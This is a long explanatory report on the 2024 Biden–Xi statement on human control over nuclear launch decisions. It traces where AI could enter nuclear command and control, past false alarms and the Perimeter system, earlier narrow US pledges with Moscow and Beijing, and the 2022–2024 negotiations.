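# The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

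## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where AI could enter

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Peru, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this affirmation, the Lima statement, in its summary of the meeting the same day.

The 2024 statement can be read as a hopeful sign that two countries competing hard over AI could still deal with one of its worst dangers, and so might manage others. A sceptic would say the two governments agreed because it required no concession, since neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles anyway. At least one fact supports the sceptics: the United States had already adopted the same rule for itself in 2022. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an article on a failed attempt at a joint pledge in 2023, pointed out that Washington would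 not have had to give anything up.

The "decision" in the Lima statement is one step in nuclear command and control, the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. Computers already do much of the work at most of the other steps.

### From a sensor to a launch

The American procedure, which is fairly well documented, starts with satellites that pick up the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile in flight. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the United States and Russia want two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone authorises retaliation. Software has sorted these signals for decades. A machine-learning model might sort them better, for instance by telling a rocket plume from sunlight on a cloud. But it would have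 to learn from examples, and nobody has a recording of a real nuclear missile attack. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher, who worked on the Lima commitment while in the US government, calls good training data for such a model "a notable challenge".

Officers at several command centres then assess the signal together on a conference call. Most calls lead to no further action. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) cites a report to the Senate that counted 1,500 to 2,000 calls a year at the lowest level in 1979 and 1980. Fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip put stray 2s into messages to the command centres. The display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2 incoming missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to start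 their engines. Officers had access to satellite and radar data that showed no attack, but still took 33 minutes to close the incident.

AI could enter at this stage by merging many feeds into one picture of the situation, which is what worries Podvig. An officer can phone a higher command centre about a strange number on a screen, but the call may not help if nobody there knows how the software produced the number.

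If the alarm still appears real after assessment, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, these advisers describe the attack and explain the options. The president can choose among prewritten war plans, which an aide carries in a case known as the "football". If there is time, the president can ask US Strategic Command, the headquarters that would carry out the order, to prepare another. Software could draft such plans faster, estimate their consequences or rank them. Dumbacher thinks planning, early warning and the handling of intelligence data are among the few areas of the current American modernisation where machine learning is likely to be used. Most of the other upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital.

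Then the president decides. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to the coast takes perhaps half that. Detecting and assessing the attack and transmitting the order would take up part of that time, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The president does not have to launch in that time, because American submarines could survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. AI could enter at this step only if someone gave it the authority to order a launch, either outright or under conditions fixed beforehand.

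Once the president decides to launch, he proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command and then to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. Officers may question whether an order is legal, though the Congressional Research Service expects this to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Machines are good at checking codes and relaying messages, and they could in principle replace the crews too. The software would then carry out a human decision, but there would be nobody further down the line who might notice that something was wrong.

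AI can inform a launch decision, make it, or execute it, and Biden and Xi spoke only of making it. Dumbacher, however, sees the main danger in AI that feeds inaccurate information into the intelligence or command system. A president who decides freely but relies on false information has still kept human control in the literal sense. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems. They assume that it mostly does supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and has little part in targeting or in advice during a crisis. This remains an assumption because every nuclear-armed state keeps its systems secret.

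### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine happened at the assessment stage. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, responsible for checking alarms from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits with the Soviet decision to add a satellite with a different viewing angle in 1984.

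Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. He also knew the warning system unusually well, because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning its programs, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The Soviet military had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

Popular accounts that credit him with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate his role. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes several checks higher up the chain of command. Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would have called the political and military leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. They would then have waited for confirmation,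 normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

Petrov based his argument about five missiles on an idea about how wars begin, which came from outside the sensor data. A program that classifies infrared images does not apply such an idea unless somebody builds it in. A human in the loop, the American phrase for a person who must act before the system can proceed, adds little if that person has no independent grounds for doubting the screen.

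### Perimeter

Perimeter, a Soviet system of the same period, came closest to automatic retaliation. The Soviets built it because they feared an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order a response.

The accounts agree on the basic machinery. Special command missiles would take off and radio the launch order to the nuclear missiles, bypassing every level in between. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which one such missile relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then fired towards the Kamchatka peninsula. The system worked only if the leadership or the General Staff had first activated it. In Podvig's account, a reserve command post then had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

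Accounts differ on how much freedom the operators at that post had. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials who confirmed key details. He concluded that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automatic. RAND, the American research organisation, likewise describes the system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig writes that the operators' degree of freedom is unknown. He adds that Soviet documents treat the fully automatic mode as a 1980s idea, in which the leadership would switch it on in a threatening period and tell the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and according to the same documents the system never operated that way.

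The documents deserve more weight than the interviews on whether the Soviet Union ever used the automatic mode. But the documents do not settle what officers at the reserve post would have done if the telephone lines were dead and all the listed conditions had been met. Russia's current practice is even harder to determine. Interfax reported that Russia had modernised Perimeter, in an article translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, but that news does not clarify the operators' role.

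The United States had the same fear and relied on people. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Perimeter did not need AI, since its automatic parts were sensors, radios and a short list of conditions. But it shows why "human control" needs a definition. Even in Blair's version, senior officers would have chosen to activate the system, and a few people would have been in the room when it fired. Biden and Xi did not define the term, so it is unclear whether this would count as human control over the decision.

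### Who gives the order in Washington and Beijing

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In China, the order comes from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, which Xi chairs. The Chinese government's own description, repeated in an April 2026 report, refers to the commission, not to any one person. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of alert, from everyday readiness to the commission's formal launch order.

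Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads and China had about 620, up from 600 a year earlier. The American total is 5,042 if it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. About 1,770 American warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, compared with perhaps 34 Chinese ones, though the Chinese figure is very uncertain. China stores nearly all its other warheads separately from their launchers, so in peacetime many people would have to do physical work before China could launch them. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

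China also has a policy of no first use, which it reaffirmed in November 2025. It promises not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to answer a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if a defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Kristensen and colleagues nonetheless find little evidence that the government has departed from the policy.

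A possible change in when China would launch its missiles matters more for AI than the size of its arsenal. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards what Chinese sources call an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire back while the attacking missiles were still in the air. Its satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. A state that plans to fire on warning has to trust its sensors much more than one that plans to wait for explosions, and it has only minutes to act. Fast software looks most useful under that time pressure, but its mistakes would also be most dangerous then. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China's new silos, satellites and drills do not necessarily show a formal shift. China may simply want to be able to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis.

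### A readout, and what kind of agreement it records

The White House summary of the Lima meeting was a readout, a government's own published account that the other side does not sign. Each government chooses what goes into its readout. The White House used "the two leaders affirmed" for points on which it was reporting agreement, including human control. It used "President Biden condemned" or "raised concerns" for statements by Biden alone, and it included no reply from Xi on North Korean troops in Russia or on Chinese trade practices.

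A joint statement is stronger than separate statements because both governments negotiate a single text and put their names to it. A treaty is stronger still because it binds its parties in international law, and arms-control treaties usually include some means of verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how, under some of their treaties, Washington and Moscow declared the number, types and locations of the weapons those treaties limited, then verified each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to see how they could establish that a person, rather than a program, makes the launch decision.

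The Lima statement concerns risk reduction, meaning measures against accident and miscalculation rather than limits on the number or type of weapons. It did not slow China's build-up or America's modernisation. It also did not result from a détente, a general easing of tension between rivals. In the same readout, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and insisted that the United States would keep restricting advanced technology on national security grounds.

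The hopeful reading requires only separability, meaning that the two governments can agree on an AI risk while their competition over AI and their wider rivalry continue. That is less than détente. The Lima statement meets this requirement in a weak sense, since Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence while disagreeing about much else. A harder test is whether they could agree to give up something that one of them wanted, so it matters whether either government was ever tempted to hand the launch decision to a machine.

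## Earlier narrow pledges between nuclear rivals, 1971 to 2022

Nuclear rivals had made each other easy promises long before the Lima statement. Four are similar enough to compare with it: a 1971 agreement on accidental war, a 1985 sentence about the futility of nuclear war, a 1998 pledge about missile targets, and a 2015 promise to stop commercial hacking. The United States was a party to all four, two with the Soviet Union and two with China. This section examines what each side gave up, whether the other side could see compliance, what followed, and whether the pledge lasted once relations got worse.

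### The accidents agreement of 1971

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on capping their missiles. Both delegations also worried about accidental war and set up a working group on it alongside the main negotiations, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971).

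*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two sides' opening positions. Moscow wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and common action if a third country attacked. Washington proposed that the two sides warn each other about nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems and certain missile launches. The final text included the American list and a mild version of the Soviet safeguards. It left out the restrictions on submarines and aircraft, which would have required both navies and air forces to give something up.

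President Nixon then let his negotiators conclude the agreement rather than hold it back as a bargaining chip. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a memo of 4 August, authorized them to do so "without waiting for the completion of other agreements in SALT". The two foreign ministers signed the agreement on 30 September.

Article 1 is the closest precedent for the Lima statement. Each side undertakes to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use "as it deems necessary", so neither had to change anything. The other articles are more concrete. Each government must tell the other immediately about an accident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear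 war. It must announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline, a direct link between the two governments set up in 1963.

Each side could check only part of the other's compliance. Its warning systems would detect a launch, so it would know if the required notice was missing. No outsider could inspect the safeguards in Article 1. The duty to report false alarms could be only partly checked, because each government judged for itself whether an incident had created a risk of war.

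An American false alarm in 1979 showed how much room the 1971 agreement left for interpretation. On 9 November, test software put a simulated Soviet attack on the live displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained in a secret message to President Carter five days later, after American newspapers had reported the story. He wrote that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". A Soviet officer who saw the American aircraft take off would have wanted the kind of call that the agreement describes, but Washington could have argued that the agreement did not apply because the missiles had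 existed only in a test program.

Even so, the two governments did more with the agreement than they told the public. In September 1976 they signed a protocol that replaced the first hotline message in an emergency with a code word and a number. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) lists the codes. "ATOM 222" meant that warning systems had detected unidentified objects, and another code covered a failed launch of an unarmed missile that might stray over the border. Both governments held the full text behind each code, so nobody would lose time drafting or translating. The protocol may have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). This is fairly good evidence that both sides took the agreement seriously,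 because they would not have needed a secret codebook if the agreement were only for show.

It is harder to show that the agreement changed what anyone did in an emergency. On 3 October 1986 an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads, north of Bermuda. Moscow informed Washington the same day, broadly in line with the 1971 agreement. But the National Security Archive (2016), which published the Soviet leadership's discussion of the accident, attributes this openness to the Chernobyl disaster that spring, when secrecy had badly damaged the Soviet Union's image, and to Mikhail Gorbachev's upcoming meeting with Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik. The Soviets had never before issued an immediate public report on an accident of this type, although the agreement was already fifteen years old.

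Eight months after the signing, the two countries concluded their first treaties limiting nuclear arms and missile defences. In *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, Smith (1971), the chief American negotiator, proposed telling the press that the accidents agreement would have "a positive influence" on the arms talks. It may have helped, but the two governments had already announced in May 1971 that they would concentrate on a missile defence deal that year, so the treaties were coming anyway.

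The 1971 agreement's link to later risk-reduction measures is clearer. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union reaffirmed their 1971 obligations when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These offices in Washington and Moscow exchange notices around the clock. In 1988 the two governments extended the notices to every launch of a long-range missile from land or sea, regardless of direction. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead.

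The agreement outlasted several periods of poor relations. It was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Notices under the 1988 agreement have continued through the war in Ukraine, as Alberque and colleagues report, though most compliance information is confidential. They have also outlasted New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no talks under way on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next* (2026).

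More ambitious schemes did worse. In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed about missile defence and could not settle who would pay, who would be liable for accidents and who would owe tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and intrusive ones tend to fail. That is probably right, but it also means that a pledge can last for decades because it requires so little of the governments that make it.

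### The Reagan–Gorbachev sentence, 1985

When Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva in November 1985, they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan conceded nothing by agreeing to this, since he had used the same words in his State of the Union address in January 1984. Two sentences later, the joint statement has a more demanding promise, now rarely quoted, that the two sides "will not seek to achieve military superiority" (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan went on developing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his planned missile shield, which Gorbachev regarded as a bid for that kind of superiority.

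Nobody could verify the sentence, because it expresses a belief, but it was useful to both men at home. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev kept repeating it in Moscow and played down the quarrel over SDI, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had given nothing away on SDI. The Archive considers the meeting important mainly because the two sides learned about each other.

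Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF. It abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and allowed inspectors to check. Causes other than the Geneva sentence can explain the treaty. Washington and Moscow had agreed to negotiate on nuclear and space arms in January 1985, ten months before Geneva. NATO had begun putting new missiles into Western Europe in 1983, so Moscow had something to gain from a trade. In February 1987, Gorbachev removed the main obstacle when he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also restrict SDI. He quoted the sentence often, so it may have made the treaty easier to defend in Moscow, but the negotiations would probably have succeeded without it.

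The sentence's most visible legacy is that governments kept repeating it. The two governments put it in the preamble of their *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (U.S. Department of State, 1987). A group in the US Congress had already proposed such centres in 1983. Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, according to *General Secretary of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Mikhail Gorbachev*, a short history by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

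On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and on 27 February Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert.

Strictly speaking, Putin had not broken his word, because the sentence rules out fighting a nuclear war but does not mention conventional invasions or nuclear threats. It survived the worst crisis between Russia and the West in decades, in the sense that none of the five governments has withdrawn it, but it survived because it did not prohibit what Putin did.

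### Not targeting each other, 1998

On 27 June 1998, President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other (The White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998). Clinton was making the first visit to China by an American president since the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989.

The United States had sought a mutual non-targeting pledge with China before Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997. Those talks failed because China also wanted a mutual pledge of no first use, which is contrary to American doctrine, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1998). China had obtained both pledges from Russia in 1994. China dropped its no-first-use demand in 1998, at least for the occasion, while the United States conceded very little.

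Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* quotes Clinton as saying that the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch. This overstated what detargeting does. A ballistic missile steers by target data in its guidance computer, which crews can remove or replace with something harmless. Under a similar American–Russian accord of 1994, the older Minuteman III missiles, whose computers need some reference point at all times, were aimed at open ocean. Such a missile would still fly if it went off by accident, but it would come down in the sea. The benefit is real but small, because an accidental war is more likely to start with a false alarm like the one Petrov faced. Leaders who believed the alarm could order a launch on purpose, and crews would restore the real targets first.

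Restoring the target coordinates takes "seconds to minutes" for the missiles under the 1994 accord, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Strategic Detargeting*, a sceptical Moscow Times commentary on the accord, said it would take "a while" for the Minuteman III, because each warhead had a fixed target, and that only about 50 newer American missiles received their targets just before launch. Neither source describes Chinese missiles. But if China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles in 1998, as it does now, loading the coordinates would have been the quickest part of preparing a launch, and detargeting would have changed even less on the Chinese side.

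Neither country could verify that the other had removed the old targets from its missiles, because satellite photographs of a silo do not show what is stored in a guidance computer. An inspector with access to the computer would learn some of the other side's best-kept secrets, and the crew could reload the old targets as soon as the inspector left. Human control over a launch decision is just as hard to verify.

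Relations soured within a year, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Neither government announced that it had resumed targeting the other, and neither could have known if the other had done so secretly. In their statement of January 2022, the five leaders repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other. Russia Matters lists the status of the American–Russian accord as "unclear", which also describes the status of the American–Chinese one.

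The undertaking also led to little else on nuclear risk. China signed a launch notification agreement with Russia in 2009 but has avoided one with the United States. Alberque and colleagues think China may fear that American intelligence would use advance notice to work out where to look.

### The pledge against commercial hacking, 2015

In September 2015, on a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying for the state. It required more than the other three pledges because American officials believed that China was stealing on a large scale, which China had always denied, and would have to stop. The Justice Department had also put pressure on China by indicting five Chinese military hackers in 2014, and in the weeks before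 Xi's visit officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China. It had found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016). Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly figures: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. These cannot all be new break-ins, because the total would then have passed 262 within a few months. Lawfare describes them as active compromises, which presumably means networks that hackers were still inside that month.

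Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that breaches had fallen by 90 percent in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its word, but nearly half of the fall came before the pledge. The count was already down to 40 in July 2015. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and links it to political and military reforms in China, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and "unprecedented action by the U.S. Government". The indictments would fit that last category, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also mentions them alongside the decline.

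The pledge still deserves some credit. By autumn 2015 the count was below ten, so most of the remaining fall happened around the time of the agreement. But the threat of sanctions came at the same time. The counts cannot show whether Chinese leaders called off hackers because they had promised to, or made the promise because they had already decided that the hacking was no longer worth it.

Compliance was easier to observe than with missile targets, but still only partly visible. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so hackers who had learned to hide better would have produced a similar decline. It saw 13 groups at work between September 2015 and June 2016, and the victims after the pledge included semiconductor firms and an American healthcare company. But FireEye couldn't always tell why the hackers had broken in. Stealing a chip design for the Chinese army was ordinary espionage,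 while China would have broken the pledge if the hackers passed the same design to a Chinese manufacturer.

By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of resuming commercial theft. In December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries, which it said violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied the charge. American officials had political reasons to make it then, and an indictment does not prove guilt, but the restraint of 2015 and 2016 probably had not lasted.

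### The four pledges compared

| Pledge | What it cost | Could the other side check? | What followed | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Sending notices, with no limits on weapons | Launch notices yes, internal safeguards no | Secret hotline codes in 1976, wider launch notices in 1988 | In force in 2020; the 1988 notices continue |
| "Cannot be won", 1985 | Nothing | No | Repetition in 1987, 2021 and 2022; a missile treaty with other causes | Nobody withdrew it, but it did not restrain Russia in 2022 |
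| Detargeting, 1998 | China dropped a demand | No | Repetition in 2022 | Nobody outside can tell |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | An end to alleged Chinese theft | Break-ins in part, motives rarely | Fewer intrusions, in a decline that began in 2014 | US officials accused China of breaking it |

Only one of these pledges asked a government to stop doing something profitable, and it is also the one that a government has been accused of breaking. This fits the sceptical reading of the Lima statement. A pledge can last indefinitely if it never stops a government from doing what it wants, so its survival is poor evidence of good faith.

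The 1971 agreement is the best reply to the sceptics, because it also required little of either side and still had practical results. This is probably because it gave officials work to do. They had to staff a hotline, draft messages and send a notice before certain tests, and over the years they found ways to do these things faster and more often. Detargeting involved only one invisible adjustment, and the 1985 sentence required no action at all. If this explanation is right, the effect of an undemanding pledge depends on whether anyone attaches a procedure to it.

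Four cases cannot prove that explanation. We cannot compare the Cold War with one that lacked the 1971 agreement, and the leaders who made these pledges were usually pursuing better relations in other ways at the time. The cases also fall into two pairs with different partners. Both pledges with Moscow came from a period when it was negotiating seriously about nuclear arms, and Beijing has been much more reluctant. Alberque and colleagues report that China turned down a naval safety agreement on the American–Soviet model because it would imply that the two countries were adversaries. The Pentagon accuses Beijing of using military talks to reward and punish the United States. In a 2025 policy paper, China complained about countries that create crises and then call for lower nuclear risks. China cut off its defence contacts with the United States in August 2022 and refused nearly all senior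 military talks until Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

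## How the pledge was negotiated, 2022 to November 2024

The Lima statement grew out of a rule that the United States, Britain and France adopted for themselves in 2022. The Biden administration then spent about two years trying to persuade China to join them. Beijing made no such pledge at a summit in November 2023, was still refusing in June 2024, and did not endorse an international text with similar wording that September. About two months later, Xi agreed to a shorter version.

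### The American, British and French commitments, 2022

The UK government published its version first, in a defence AI strategy of 15 June 2022. It promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however Britain used AI in its strategic systems, and it encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment. "Political" presumably means control by elected leaders rather than by any military officer.

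Six weeks later the three allies made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a joint working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a national decision on the use of nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy and offered it, along with eight other measures, for the whole conference to endorse. But the paper's first paragraph condemned Russia's "war of aggression" against Ukraine, so Russia was unlikely to adopt it.

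American officials usually quote the version in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of nuclear policy. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Of the three governments' promises, only the British one mentions AI, and the other two would apply equally to a 1980s machine like Perimeter.

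The American promise covers more than the launch decision. "Informing" the president includes the sensors, the assessment calls and the briefing on options, and "executing" includes what happens after the order. A person must stay involved in every "critical" action at each of these steps, but the Pentagon did not define "critical".

The United States gave up little by making the promise, partly because of how it plans to respond to an attack. In the same part of the review, the Pentagon says that the country does not rely on launching while an attack is under way, and that it expects the president would have time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. The promise would constrain a state more if it planned to launch on warning, as the Pentagon thinks China may come to do, because people would have less time to decide.

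The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, claims some credit for the wording. It had urged the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, to stress human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. It also wanted "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a command system from escalating without human approval. The group says the commission took up these ideas in its final report and so influenced the 2022 review. The group has an interest in claiming influence, but the wording is similar enough to make its account plausible.

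### The American declaration loses its nuclear clause, 2023

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the summit, the US State Department published a political declaration listing non-binding practices that it hoped other countries would endorse. One item recommended that all states do what the allies had promised in 2022. States "should maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

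At the same summit, China did join a separate "call to action", in which 57 governments asked for more dialogue and for national strategies on military AI. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023) notes that the 57 included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. When that article appeared in October, Washington had not announced any endorsements of its own declaration.

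Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, brought the nuclear rule into arms control policy that June. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association*, Sullivan (2023) proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, start by notifying one another of missile launches. That might build momentum for other steps, such as crisis communications between the five capitals, more openness about nuclear policy and budgets, and "maintaining a 'human-in-the-loop' for command, control, and employment of nuclear weapons". The speech listed human control as one of several possible steps, but a Deccan Herald report described the plan as a global accord that would never let an AI program authorise nuclear use without a human.

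Sullivan was pessimistic about China, which had declined to disclose the size of its nuclear forces or to give notice of launches. He said he had not yet seen Beijing willing to "compartmentalize strategic stability from broader issues in the relationship". American officials regarded this separation as the foundation of nuclear diplomacy with Moscow, and they thought China rejected it.

The declaration lost its nuclear clause by November 2023. In September, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, was still promoting human control over nuclear decisions as one of the declaration's principles on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, according to VOA. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), has ten practices where the February draft had twelve, and none of them mentions nuclear weapons. The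 closest it comes is a call for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and for training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

Jenkins explained the deletion at the United Nations on 13 November. She said that many governments had welcomed the nuclear clause, but that consultations had shown the subject "requires much more discussion" and the State Department did not want it to become "a stumbling block". She did not name the governments that had objected. Lawfare took China to be one of them and concluded that there were others.

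Deleting the nuclear clause may well have helped the declaration win support. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and more joined over the following days. But Washington had also had nine months to lobby and had changed other parts of the text, so the nuclear clause may not have been what held governments back.

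Other diplomatic efforts also addressed AI in nuclear forces as part of broader discussions. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found no governance framework devoted solely to the subject as of March 2025.

### Woodside, November 2023

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that they were about to pledge to ban AI from the control of nuclear warheads and from autonomous weapons such as drones. Earlier that month, American and Chinese officials had held a rare meeting on arms control and non-proliferation.

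No pledge came, but Biden's aides said that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI in general but did not set up formal talks on AI in nuclear command. Xi and Wang seemed serious about wanting a hotline-like channel for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

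The American request was ambitious. Two days before the summit, Jenkins had told the United Nations that Washington had dropped the nuclear clause from its declaration to make endorsement easier. The administration now hoped for much the same commitment from its main rival, though the two countries had hardly ever discussed military AI.

Lawfare suggested that the offer may have suffered from "reactive devaluation", the bias of thinking less of a proposal because an adversary makes it. The pledge required little of Washington. Sceptics see this as the reason the two governments could agree, but it may have been an obstacle at Woodside, because Beijing would have gained no American concession in return for signing.

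### Appeals and talks in Geneva, spring 2024

No further arms control meeting followed the one in November 2023. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China gave no "substantive response" to three American proposals and declined to schedule another meeting. According to Asia Financial, the United States wanted to discuss improving crisis communications, reducing tensions in space and giving advance notice of missile launches. In February 2024, China urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a no-first-use treaty among themselves first. A similar demand had held up the detargeting pledge in 1997.

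On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", in remarks that Fox News published. He said Britain and France had joined the United States in this commitment, and that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". Dean mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 commitments had also covered the actions that inform and execute it. His version was therefore already close to the one Xi would accept in Lima.

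The AI talks agreed at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May. The American delegation announced beforehand included Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology; and officials from the White House and the state and commerce departments. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a hotel.

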